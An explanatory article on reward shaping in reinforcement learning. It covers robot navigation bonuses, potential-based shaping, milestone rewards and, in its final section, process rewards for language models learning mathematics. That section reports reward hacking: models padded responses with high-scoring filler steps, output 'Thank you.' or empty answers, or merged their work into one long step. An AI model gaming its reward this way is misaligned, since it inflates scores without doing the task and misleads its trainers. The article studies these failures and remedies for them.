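Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents to find their way around London, Paris and New York using Google Street View images. An agent moved between panoramas about 10 m apart and had 1,000 steps to reach one destination after another. Coming within 100 m of a destination counted as reaching it. The reward for arriving, r, was proportional to the length of the shortest route from the agent's position when it was given the destination, so taking a longer route did not increase r.

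Because destinations could be kilometres away, the agent also got early rewards within 200 m of the goal. The early reward at distance d was r × (200 − d)/100, where r is the reward for arriving, so it was 0.1r at 190 m and 0.9r at 110 m. Without a limit, an agent could stay at 110 m and earn almost the full arrival reward on every step. Mirowski and colleagues gave the early reward only once per panorama, and only if the agent was getting closer, to stop it from "harvesting" rewards around the goal.

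Mirowski and colleagues concede that a longer path could still earn slightly more. The difference depends on the streets. An agent that walks straight towards the destination passes panoramas 190, 180 and so on down to 110 m away, and collects 4.5r in early rewards. If the street runs at an angle, so that each panorama is only 5 m closer than the last, the agent collects 9.5r. (The training program capped single rewards at 1, which changes these ratios if r is large.) The longer path also leaves less time for later destinations, so it isn't always the better choice. To measure success, they reported only the arrival rewards, which a longer path can't inflate.

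They kept the zone of early rewards small for another reason. Larger zones made the task much easier to learn, but the agent might then follow the rising rewards instead of learning to use the description of its destination. Most of the help came from a curriculum, which began with destinations within 500 m and gradually moved them further away.

### Rewarding only a new best distance

A stricter rule rewards the agent only for getting closer to the goal than it has been so far in the episode. Suppose a robot comes within 3 m of its target, backs off to 5 m and returns to 3 m. It earns nothing for the return and starts earning again only when it gets closer than 3 m. These rewards can't add up to more than the starting distance times the reward per metre, whatever path the robot takes.

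In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) used this rule to train simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to pick up objects and move them to a target. They note that it stops the robots from hovering to collect a proximity reward, because it rewards only movement towards the goal. *Harmonic Mobile Manipulation* (2023) uses the same rule for a robot that drives to an object and then manipulates it.

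Hao's simulated arm used a looser version, which rewarded any reduction in distance since the previous step. Both versions allow detours because neither subtracts reward when the arm moves away. But the looser one lets the arm collect reward for the same centimetre repeatedly by moving back and forth, and only the separate penalties in Hao's reward discourage this.

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned the video game Sonic the Hedgehog into a benchmark. Its standard reward is positive for moving right, towards the end of the level, and negative for moving left, but some levels require the player to go left for a long time. One of the agents performed considerably better when it was rewarded only for getting further right than before in the episode, so that moving left carried no penalty. This reward still doesn't show the agent when to turn back. In one level, an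 average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to go left and regain the lost ground, which is about 300 to 450 steps without any reward for progress.

The reward should also be for the improvement alone. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Exploring BSM Model Spaces* (2024), in which an agent searches for new theories of particle physics, tried a reward equal to the new record score plus the improvement over the old one. An agent that goes straight from a score of 0 to 3 gets 3 + 3 = 6. If it passes through 1 and 2 on the way, it gets 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, so it earns more by improving in smaller steps. The paper also tried fixed rewards for passing certain scores for the first time. These give the same total for every successful search, but the designer has to choose many more settings, and the agent gets no credit for small improvements between milestones.

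### What a one-time bonus still allows

Even if the agent can collect a bonus only once, it may take a detour to get it. Suppose the charging robot starts at a junction, ten moves from a dock worth 20. At γ = 0.99, going straight there returns 0.99⁹ × 20, or about 18.3. Five moves down a side passage is a marker with a one-time bonus, which the designer put there because it is on the way from most other starting points. Going to the marker and back takes ten moves, after which docking returns only 16.5. The detour lowers the return from docking by about 1.7, and any bonus above about 1.8 makes it worthwhile. With a bonus of 5, the detour returns 21.3 in total. Without discounting or a step penalty, any positive bonus would make the detour worthwhile if the agent had time for it.

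Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, observed such a detour in a grid world with locked doors. The agent received a reward of 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened. The shortest route to the goal took 12 steps, and a longer route with more doors took 24. When the goal was worth 10, all 100 agents took the 24-step route after training. When it was worth 1,000, they averaged 12.2 steps. With their discount factor of γ = 0.9, the extra 12 steps reduce the discounted value of the smaller goal reward from 3.1 to 0.9, a loss the extra bonuses can make up for. The larger reward falls from 314 to 89, which is more than the bonuses can offset. Even with the larger reward, agents averaged more than 22 steps after 150 episodes and found the short route only later.

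The agent may also stop once it has collected the bonus. Waiting then earns nothing, so the agent finishes only if finishing has a positive expected return. Suppose the earlier robot, for which a risky docking attempt has an expected return of −10, gets a one-time bonus of 5 for reaching the square beside the dock. It will collect the 5 and stay there. Raising the bonus to 50 makes no difference, because the robot already has the bonus when it decides whether to dock. Its return would rise during training even though it never docks.

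Petrenko and colleagues designed their reward to avoid a similar outcome. If the arm could earn rewards for lifting the object and for moving it towards the target at the same time, it might slide the object to the edge of the table nearest the target and then stop trying to pick it up, because it might drop the object. They therefore reward movement towards the target only after the arm has lifted the object 15 cm.

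However, the lifting reward is not limited in the same way as the distance rewards. On every step until the object reaches 15 cm, the arm earns a reward proportional to the object's height, so it could keep collecting rewards by holding the object at 14 cm until time runs out. Whether this earns more than lifting the object higher depends on the one-time bonus at 15 cm and the rewards that follow.

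### Taking the bonuses back after success

A designer can remove the incentive for detours by subtracting the bonuses when the agent succeeds. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does this for agents in a grid world that follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key". It gives the agent a bonus λ for completing a simpler instruction that helps with the task, such as going to the red ball. The agent can earn the bonus only once per episode for each simpler instruction.

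If the agent completes the task at step N, the program subtracts γ^(t−N) × λ from the last reward for each bonus earned at step t. To offset discounting, the deduction is larger than the bonus, as in the conversion by Forbes and colleagues. The robot with the side passage, for example, loses about 5.8 for its bonus of 5. Each successful episode then has the same return as it would without bonuses, so the fastest route is again the best.

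If the agent fails, it keeps its bonuses. Subtracting them after a failure too would also leave the best policy unchanged, but Mirchandani and colleagues argue that failed episodes would then all return zero, and the agent might learn little from partial progress. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) instead cancels the bonuses at the end of every episode. It argues that most agents have trouble connecting such a late deduction with the earlier bonuses, so the bonuses still act as encouragement.

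If the agent keeps its bonuses after failing, a large bonus can make failure more rewarding than success, as the table shows for the robot with the side passage.

| Plan | Bonus of 5, kept | Bonus of 5, subtracted on success | Bonus of 20, kept | Bonus of 20, subtracted on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the dock | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Fetch the bonus, then dock | 21.3 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 16.5 |
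| Fetch the bonus and never dock | 4.8 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

With the subtraction, the robot takes the direct route if the bonus is 5, but if the bonus is 20, its best plan is to collect the bonus and never dock.

Mirchandani and colleagues prevent this by limiting the size of the bonus. If an episode lasts at most H steps, success on the last step is worth r_H, and there are n simple instructions, it is enough that

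λ < γᴴ × r_H / n.

All the bonuses together are then worth less than the latest possible success. This limit on λ can be very low. In one of their tasks, H is 128, n is 36, and the reward for success falls from 20 at the start of the episode to 2 at the end. At γ = 0.99, λ must be below about 0.015, less than a thousandth of the reward for a quick success. A designer who knows more about the task can use a larger bonus. If the best policy never needs more than 30 steps and only five of the instructions apply, the limit rises to about 2.3.

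The guarantee covers only states from which the agent can still complete the task in time. The method also depends on a classifier that detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction. Mirchandani and colleagues trained it on negative examples and 15,000 positive examples per set of instructions. They found that 2,000 examples worked as well, but with 100 the classifier was right only 66% of the time and the agent failed to learn properly.

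They compared their method with training without bonuses on six tasks, with three runs each. Agents with bonuses learned faster when they had to find objects or pick up a key before opening a door. The bonuses didn't help when the simple instructions were nearly as hard as the task itself, and helped only a little on a task with more than 1.5 million possible instructions.

Designers can also take back a bonus as soon as the agent undoes the progress that earned it. In *Whole-Body Control of a Mobile Manipulator using End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a robot arm earns rewards while holding its position near a target for a required time. If it leaves the area early, it immediately loses everything it has earned there, so it can't collect extra reward by repeatedly leaving and coming back.

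### When milestones are certain to help

Zhai and colleagues prove that intermediate rewards speed up learning if the milestones are one-way, meaning that the agent can visit each of them at most once in an episode. In Pacman, for example, the state includes the remaining food pellets, so after eating a pellet the player can return to the same square but not to the same state. Picking up a key that the agent can't put down is also one-way. Reaching a square in a maze is not, because the agent can leave and walk back to it.

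The proofs concern an algorithm that repeatedly updates the estimated return of every state from those of its neighbours. Information about a reward spreads one step per round of updates, so with a reward only at the goal, the agent needs as many rounds as there are steps from start to goal. If every route passes through the same one-way milestones in the same order, rewarding those milestones reduces the number of rounds to the number of steps in the longest gap between them. In a 100-step corridor with a milestone every ten steps, the agent needs 10 rounds instead of 100 and still takes the shortest path.

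If different routes have different milestones, the agent can reach the goal by always going to the nearest milestone, since it can't revisit any and will eventually run out of them. But it might skip the nearest one for another that is slightly further away and leads to more bonuses. To rule this out, the theorem limits the goal's reward relative to the bonuses and in effect requires

γ + γʰ ≤ 1,

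where h is the smallest number of steps between milestones. (The theorem also lists a range of rewards for sums above 1, but its lower end is then higher than its upper end.) At γ = 0.9, milestones have to be at least 22 steps apart, and at γ = 0.99, at least 459. Few tasks meet this condition. It is sufficient but not necessary, though, and the agents in the grid world with doors reached the goal at γ = 0.9 with milestones much closer together.

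The proofs also assume that actions have predictable effects, that all bonuses are equal and that no reward is negative, so they don't cover the robot that stops before a risky attempt to dock.

A Pacman experiment by Zhai and colleagues shows how much the type of milestone matters, although the theory doesn't cover the game's moving ghost. The agent got 10 for winning and −10 for losing. After 1,000 training episodes, it won 0.6% of games without other rewards and 78% with a reward of 1 for each pellet. After 2,500 episodes, it won 96% without the pellet reward and 98.4% with it, so the reward mainly sped up learning. When the researchers added a reward of 1 for every step survived, which the agent can earn repeatedly, it won only 12.9% after 2,500 episodes. It concentrated on avoiding the ghost instead of eating pellets, and was eventually caught.

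### Recording which bonuses the agent has earned

With a one-time bonus, the best action can depend on whether the agent has already collected it. The robot at the junction should enter the side passage if the bonus of 5 is still there and go to the dock if it isn't. If its state contains only its position, it can't distinguish these situations. A policy that always enters the passage never docks and has a return of 4.8, while one that never enters has a return of 18.3. The robot does slightly better by tossing a coin each time it reaches the junction, for an expected return of about 19.1. Adding to the state whether the robot has collected the bonus raises this to 21.3.

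Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, studied this problem for exploration bonuses, including a reward of 1 for the first visit to each state. An agent that can't see where it has been can't predict whether a move will earn the reward. The researchers added the record of visits to the agent's state, which makes the reward predictable but gives the agent many more states to learn about. Agents with this record explored better in tasks that included mazes and three-dimensional environments.

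A short record is often enough. Petrenko and colleagues give their agent the closest distances so far and a flag for whether it has picked up the object. *Dynamic Subgoal-based Exploration via Bayesian Optimization* (2019) adds a counter of completed subgoals to the state and uses it to switch the reward to the next one. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an agent playing the video game Minecraft gets 1 for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, once per episode. It also sees the largest number of each item it has held so far, which identifies the rewards it has already earned. (Its average return was 9.1, but it obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, so a high total from milestones need not mean that the agent often completes the task.)

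An agent with memory can keep its own record of which milestones it has already been rewarded for. For this reason, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes bonuses for novelty within an episode and the agent's memory as "structurally coupled". Mirowski and colleagues used a network that carries information from step to step and receives the previous reward as an input. The record isn't always essential, since the agent that played Sonic improved even though the screen doesn't show the farthest right it has been.

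Adding the record to the state can also restore the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Suppose the state includes the closest distance so far, and the potential is the negative of that distance. The reward for a new best distance is then the change in potential, without the discount factor γ. If the designer includes γ and sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, the reward leaves the best policy unchanged and doesn't penalize the agent for backing away from a wall.

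## Whether potential-based rewards help agents learn in practice

The guarantee for potential-based shaping concerns how policies rank by return, but a training run may never find the top-ranked policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes the guarantee as covering where learning would finally settle, not how soon, and adds that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. If a designer makes a sign error, for example, the potential may fall as the robot approaches the charging dock. Docking still has the highest return, but each step towards the dock immediately loses reward and each step away gains some. The robot has to dock by chance several times before it learns that the early losses are worth it, and in a long corridor that may take longer than the designer can wait.

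### Distance and subgoals in grid worlds

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their theorem on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. According to Klassen's slides, a move went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step had a reward of −1, without discounting. An agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so from distance d it needs about d/0.8 steps. Ng, Harada and Russell used −d/0.8 as the potential, which is close to the ideal potential, the highest expected return from each state. With this potential, a move towards the goal has an average shaped reward of −1 + 0.8/0.8 = 0, and a move away has an average of −2. They also tried half this potential, which changes the averages to −0.5 and −1.5.

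In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t fixed at 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The paper compares this potential with a more finely tuned one and concludes that shaping can help even when the potential is far from ideal.

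These grids had no walls, so the distance to the goal was also the length of the shortest route. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested what happens when the two differ. Their agents saw only a small area around them and had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. The agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest route than without shaping. With a potential based on straight-line distance, they learned no faster, and more than twice as many died in the lava early in training.

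Even with the shortest-route potential, some agents with a narrow view got stuck in loops and never learned the version of the task that had a wall instead of lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the loops came from the small bonus a negative potential gives at each step, but changing that bonus to a small penalty did not stop them.

### A potential acts like a set of starting estimates

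Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what a potential does during training. The proof is for Q-learning, the method Koenig and Simmons used in their work on exploration. After each action, the agent moves its estimate of that action's value part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times its best estimate in the next state. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with each estimate raised by the state's potential.

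For example, suppose the last two squares before the dock have potentials of 5 and 10. Docking earns a reward of 20, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and each update moves the value estimate halfway to its target.

| Move | Agent | Estimate before | Reward | γ × best next estimate | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third square to fourth | With shaping | 0 | 4.9 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Third square to fourth | With raised estimates | 5 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.45 |
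| Fourth square to dock | With shaping | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fourth square to dock | With raised estimates | 10 | 20 | 0 | 15 |

Both agents raise their estimates by 2.45 and then by 5. The second agent's estimates stay higher by exactly the potential after these and all later updates, because its higher estimates add to each update the same γΦ(next) − Φ(current) that the first agent gets as a reward. The gap is the same for every action in a square, so two agents that choose actions by comparing estimates behave identically.

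Wiewiora therefore recommends setting the starting values, rather than changing the rewards, for an agent with a table of estimates. The equivalence also means that a potential can harm learning in the same way as bad starting values. For example, estimates that start too low can make the search for the goal take exponentially long.

A neural network has no table to fill in, so shaping rewards can be the easier way to supply the same information. Wiewiora suggested that they might still help there but left the analysis to others. In some of these agents, the network stores the policy itself instead of estimating returns, and training makes an action more likely when a high return follows it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping leaves the average update of such an agent unchanged, because the shaping rewards from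 any state onwards add up to minus that state's potential, whichever action the agent takes.

However, shaping can make the updates noisier. Suppose an agent chooses at random between a right action worth 2 and a wrong one worth 0, and the episode then ends. Training pushes the policy towards the chosen action by the amount of the reward, or away from it if the reward is negative. Without shaping, the push towards the right action is 2 or 0, with an average of 1. With a potential of 1, the rewards become 1 and −1, and the push is 1 either way. With a potential of 10, they become −8 and −10, so the push is −8 after the right action and +10 after the wrong one. The average is still 1, but the agent needs many more attempts to detect it. Gupta and colleagues point out that the ideal potential can add noise in this way early in training, when the agent's returns are still far below the best possible.

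Most current algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate returns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that once the critic has learned to subtract the potential from its estimates, shaping doesn't change the updates. Any benefit must come earlier, while those estimates are still poor.

### Adding a constant to the potential

Even an ideal potential can fail, depending on the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave Q-learning agents the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

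The cause is the threshold that Matignon and colleagues described, applied to the shaped reward. With the ideal potential, the best action earns exactly 0. If the estimates start at 1, even that action earns less than estimated, so the agent tries others. If they start at −1, a slightly bad move earns more than estimated, so the agent repeats it.

A step penalty causes the same mismatch. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, the estimates start at 0, and a step closer to the goal earns 0.02 in shaping. The total is then −0.98 for a step toward the goal and about −1.02 for a step away. Both are below the starting estimate, so the agent moves on to untried actions and makes little use of the shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko solve this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except terminal ones. At γ = 0.95, lowering the potentials by 20 adds 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1 to every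 step between non-terminal states, which cancels the penalty. An action's estimate then rises after a step toward the goal and falls after a step away.

The researchers tried several constants on a grid where the potential was a perfect guide. When only the goal gave a reward, agents found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched their starting estimates. With a penalty of 1 per step, again only the matching constant led to fast learning, but some runs failed completely because of the large reward at time limits described earlier.

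The method also worked with neural networks on two standard problems. In Mountain Car, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to reach the top, and it loses 1 point per step until it does. With speed as the potential, agents solved the task reliably only when the constant added 0 or 1 to the reward at each step. Adding 1, which cancels the penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, an agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole balanced, and the potential measured how upright the pole was. Agents learned faster than they did without shaping when the constant left the reward unchanged or lowered it, but their performance stayed near zero when the constant raised it.

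### A humanoid that learns to run

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested potentials on a much harder problem, a simulated humanoid that had to run and turn at commanded speeds. The basic reward was for following the commands smoothly. The researchers then added three hints about posture: keep the torso upright, keep it 0.6 m above the ground, and keep the legs symmetrical. One group of agents received these hints as direct rewards on every step, and another received them as potentials, so that only a change in posture earned anything.

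Agents given hints as potentials, agents given hints as direct rewards, and agents given no hints all performed similarly over ten runs each. Those with potentials learned only slightly faster and scored only slightly higher on the basic reward. Their results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for direct rewards and 2.0 without hints. Agents without hints ran with their legs turned inward and often fell while turning, and both kinds of hint corrected these problems.

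Potentials and direct rewards differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weight of each hint by factors from 0.1 to 10. Performance with potentials hardly changed. With large direct rewards, the agents held the requested posture even when that made them run worse, especially when the hint was to stay upright, because a runner's torso naturally sways. Even at the tuned weights, agents with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the suggested 0.6 m, while those with potentials averaged 0.639 m. The humanoid's task has no goal that ends the episode, so the experiment doesn't test hovering, but a direct posture reward has the same flaw as a reward for waiting beside the dock.

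Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping formula because training was unstable with it. This is probably because their humanoid robot acts 100 times a second, so its posture barely changes in one step. Suppose the charging robot has the potential 10 − distance in metres and is 1 m from the dock. At γ = 0.99, it earns a positive shaping reward only if it gets more than 0.09 m closer in one step. At 100 steps a second, the shaping reward for approaching the dock is therefore negative unless the robot drives faster than about 9 m/s. Leaving out γ restores the right sign but, as explained earlier, adds a direct reward of 1% of the potential at each step. For the humanoid, this is at most 0.06 per step, compared with up to 15 for following the commands.

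### Hints about actions

Gupta and colleagues found tasks in which potential-based shaping ruined learning. They gave agents hints in the form of extra rewards, some of which were for choosing the same action as a known controller. They compared three ways of using a hint: adding it directly to the task reward, treating it as if it were a potential, and letting their own method, BARFI, learn how much weight to give it. The table shows average returns. The maximum is 500 for Cart Pole and 1 for Mountain Car.

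| Task and hint | Added directly | Used as a potential | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, copy a good controller | 498.9 | 9.0 | 487.2 |
| Cart Pole, do the opposite | 9.0 | 500.0 | 475.5 |
| Mountain Car, push in the direction of motion | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Mountain Car, go fast | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Their explanation is that the guarantee doesn't apply, because a potential may depend only on the state and these hints also depend on the action. In Cart Pole, the good hint was worth 5 for copying the controller and −1 for any other action. An agent that copies the controller on every step gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 each time, which may discourage copying. A larger effect follows from the telescoping sum. Shaping subtracts the potential from the value of each action, so here it subtracts 5 from the good action and adds 1 to any other. This in effect reverses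 the hint, which also explains why the bad hint produced a perfect score.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into an action-dependent potential in 2015, and that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. Behboudian's group instead reduces the shaping rewards to zero by the end of training.

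The last row of the table needs a different explanation, because speed depends only on the state and is a legitimate potential. Müller and Kudenko's agents learned Mountain Car with a potential based on speed, but they received a reward of −1 per step and updated their estimates after each step. Gupta and colleagues instead gave a reward only at the top of the hill and used algorithms that adjust the policy directly. Shaping doesn't change these algorithms' average update, so an agent that never reaches the top may learn nothing from the potential.

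BARFI trains the agent on a weighted mixture of the task reward and an extra reward meant as a hint, and adjusts the weights to improve the resulting policy's score on the task reward alone. The weights can differ from state to state. In a grid world with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 50 for every visit to the centre, agents trained on the plain sum of the two rewards learned to loop around the centre. BARFI's weights turned the centre bonus into a penalty. However, BARFI needs more computation and has more settings to tune, and it can evaluate the extra reward only if the agent sometimes earns the task reward.

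A formally correct potential can also make an agent too cautious. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on agents that must obey safety rules, tested potentials generated automatically from a description of the task. With these potentials, one algorithm became slightly unstable and settled on a worse policy. A second algorithm collapsed to the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward.

### Potentials from vision-language models

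A designer who cannot write down a measure of progress can get one from a model that understands images and text. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gives such a model a short description of the goal and pairs of images from training, and asks which image in each pair is closer to the goal. A smaller network learns a score from the answers. The method scales this score to between 0 and 0.9 and uses it as the potential.

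The paper tested this on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave, with five runs each. In the five tasks where the model's answers were better than chance, agents learned faster with the potential-based reward than with the task reward alone, even though only 55% to 75% of those answers were correct. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the order. When agents received the learned score directly as a reward instead, it interfered with learning in three of the five tasks. In the other two of the seven tasks, the answers were no better than guesses, and the potential gave only a slight improvement.

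To test how much wrong answers hurt learning, the researchers replaced the model with a program that knew the true positions and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Agents that had to open a door learned faster when at least 60% of the answers were right. When fewer than 50% were right, they did worse at first than agents without shaping. They still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong, and eventually overtook the agents without shaping. The researchers suggest that a wrong potential may still have made the agents explore more.

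This is encouraging, but the task was forgiving. Episodes ran for a fixed time and the arm earned 1 for every step with the door open, so it gained nothing by delaying. The agents also found the goal through ordinary exploration often enough to correct the false hint, which might not happen in a long maze.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026), which also computes potentials from images, warns that the guarantee doesn't apply because an image shows only part of the state. This seems too cautious. If the same state always produces the same image, each state still has one fixed potential, and the shaping rewards cancel as usual. The drawback is that states that look alike get the same potential.

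### Choosing a potential, a step penalty or both

If an untrained agent reaches the goal often enough by chance, a step penalty is the safer choice because it gives no guidance that could be wrong. Vasan and colleagues' rule of ten hits in 20,000 steps is a quick way to check. A potential is worth the effort when the agent almost never reaches the goal and the designer can measure progress along a route the agent can take. It is also a good replacement for direct rewards for posture or position, since its weight needs less tuning. When the agent needs help finding the goal and also has a reason to wait beside it, the designer should use both a potential and a step penalty.

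The potential should generally stay below the reward for the goal. If docking is worth 20 and the potential beside the dock is 30, the docking step earns −10, and an inexperienced robot may learn to avoid it. Müller and Kudenko derive limits on the potential, which should lie between zero and the goal reward if ordinary steps earn nothing and the starting estimates are near zero. The work with vision-language models sets the maximum at 0.9 of the goal reward, which would give the robot a range of 0 to 18.

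The designer can also cancel a step penalty on ordinary steps by subtracting a constant from the potential. For a penalty of 0.6 at γ = 0.99, the constant is 60. The robot then gets an extra 60 at any true ending, including a crash, so this is advisable only if reaching the goal is the only true ending. If an episode stops at a time limit that exists only for training, the program should keep the potential and bootstrap, so that the robot doesn't get a false reward for running out of time.

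Before training, it helps to calculate the shaping reward for a typical step forward and a typical step back. If the step forward earns a negative reward, as it did for the robot at 100 steps a second, the designer can make each action last longer or leave γ out of the shaping formula. If γ is left out, the potential should be zero at the goal and negative everywhere else, so that the change adds a small penalty that shrinks as the potential rises, instead of a reward for waiting. This penalty can't trap the agent behind a wall if the potential measures distance along the shortest route, because every step of the detour then lowers the penalty.

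## Language models paid for intermediate steps

A language model learning mathematics by reinforcement learning has the same problem of sparse rewards as a robot in a long corridor. The state is the question plus the text written so far, each action adds to the text, and the episode ends when the model stops writing or reaches a length limit. Usually only the finished response earns a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, designers commonly leave out discounting because every response has a finite length.

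A designer can guide the model with process rewards, which are rewards for intermediate steps of its reasoning, such as one line of a calculation. These rewards usually come from a process reward model, a second network trained to tell good steps from bad ones.

A language model can keep adding plausible-looking steps that earn reward without bringing it closer to the answer. This isn't strictly circling, because the text only grows and the model never returns to an earlier state. For the same reason, rewarding each state only once doesn't stop the model from collecting these rewards. The model also decides how many steps to write and where each one ends, which gives it more control over the reward than a robot has.

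### Filler steps that raise the return

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the classic demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of difficult problems. To label steps for the process reward model, they had a larger language model try to finish each partial solution eight times, and counted a step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The weakness of this method is that it usually counts an irrelevant remark in a sound solution as correct, because such a remark rarely stops the larger model from finishing the solution.

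With a reward for correct answers only, the model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When the researchers added process rewards, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and later fell further. The responses grew longer, with more steps. In one example, the model opened with short headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps, each a single word or symbol, scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the return for the whole response reached 146. A step could earn at most 1 and a correct answer earned 5, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

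The model could in principle have padded its response and still given the right answer, just as the undiscounted robot waits beside the dock until the last moment and then docks. But a correct answer made up so little of the return that a wrong one barely reduced it.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, replaces the score r of each step with

min(r − η, 0),

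where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and a filler step that scores 0.13 loses 0.67. Since no step can earn a positive reward, padding can't raise the return.

The second remedy, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a response with K steps, step k earns

r_k − r_(k+1).

The exceptions are the second-to-last step, which earns its full score, and the last step, which earns no process reward because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The process rewards for the whole response then add up to

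(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + r_(K−1) = r₁.

The process rewards add up to the score of the first step, however many steps the model writes. From any later step k onwards, they add up to r_k, the score of step k, so training credits each step with its own score and gives it nothing extra for the filler that follows.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, but the term left over is the score of the first step, which the model writes, rather than a term for the starting state, which the agent can't choose. The model can therefore still gain from a plausible opening, but by at most 1, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

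Both remedies prevented the collapse, but the process rewards then improved accuracy only slightly. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for the answer reward alone. When the model sampled its words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, using both remedies raised accuracy from 27.1% to 28.2%.

Gao and colleagues also tested two simpler remedies on correct solutions that they had artificially padded. Neither a fixed penalty per step nor an adjustment for response length was reliable, and each gave some kinds of padded solution a higher score than the original. A fixed penalty fails whenever a filler step scores more than the penalty.

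*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists Clip and Delta among the remedies for repetition and excessive length. But process rewards may not help even when they no longer encourage padding. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many process reward designs on three model sizes and two datasets, with scores from rules, language models and measures of uncertainty, and none helped. Suitable step rewards also differed greatly between linear algebra and logic.

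### Scoring a response by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace the problem to adding up the scores. When people use a process reward model to choose among finished responses, they usually rank each response by its lowest-scoring step, because one mistake can ruin a solution. Cheng and colleagues use the same rule in training. If the worst step is step w, the return from step t is

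min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w.

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The first three each get a return of 0.4, and the last gets 0. Adding ten more steps that score 0.9 would not change these returns. In practice, the program gets almost the same result by multiplying each score by a weight close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, so the rest of the training code can still add up rewards.

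One training example shows the effect of summing step rewards. The model had to rotate a complex number, and it wrote three planning steps and then six calculation steps, some of them wrong. The planning steps scored well and the wrong calculations scored badly. With summed rewards, training made the planning steps more likely and the wrong calculation steps less likely. Over many problems, this teaches a model to plan and never calculate. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, training made every step less likely, with the largest reduction for the first wrong step.

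They tested both rules on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. When the minimum step score was used instead, the model reached an average of 49.3, though no correct answers were provided during training. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right scored 48.3 and needed about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

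However, scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step favors very short responses instead, because an extra step can never raise the minimum and may lower it. At training step 270, the model trained only on process rewards began to output "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these responses high scores because it scores each step without checking whether a solution follows. Similarly, a penalty for each step can lead a robot to crash, because ending the episode early avoids further penalties.

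Answers to a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent this in the main runs, and the average score rose to 53.3. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On two other base models, the combination beat answer rewards alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

Cheng and colleagues describe two further failures. When they compared each response with the other responses' average score per step, responses with more steps did worse, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model produced long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

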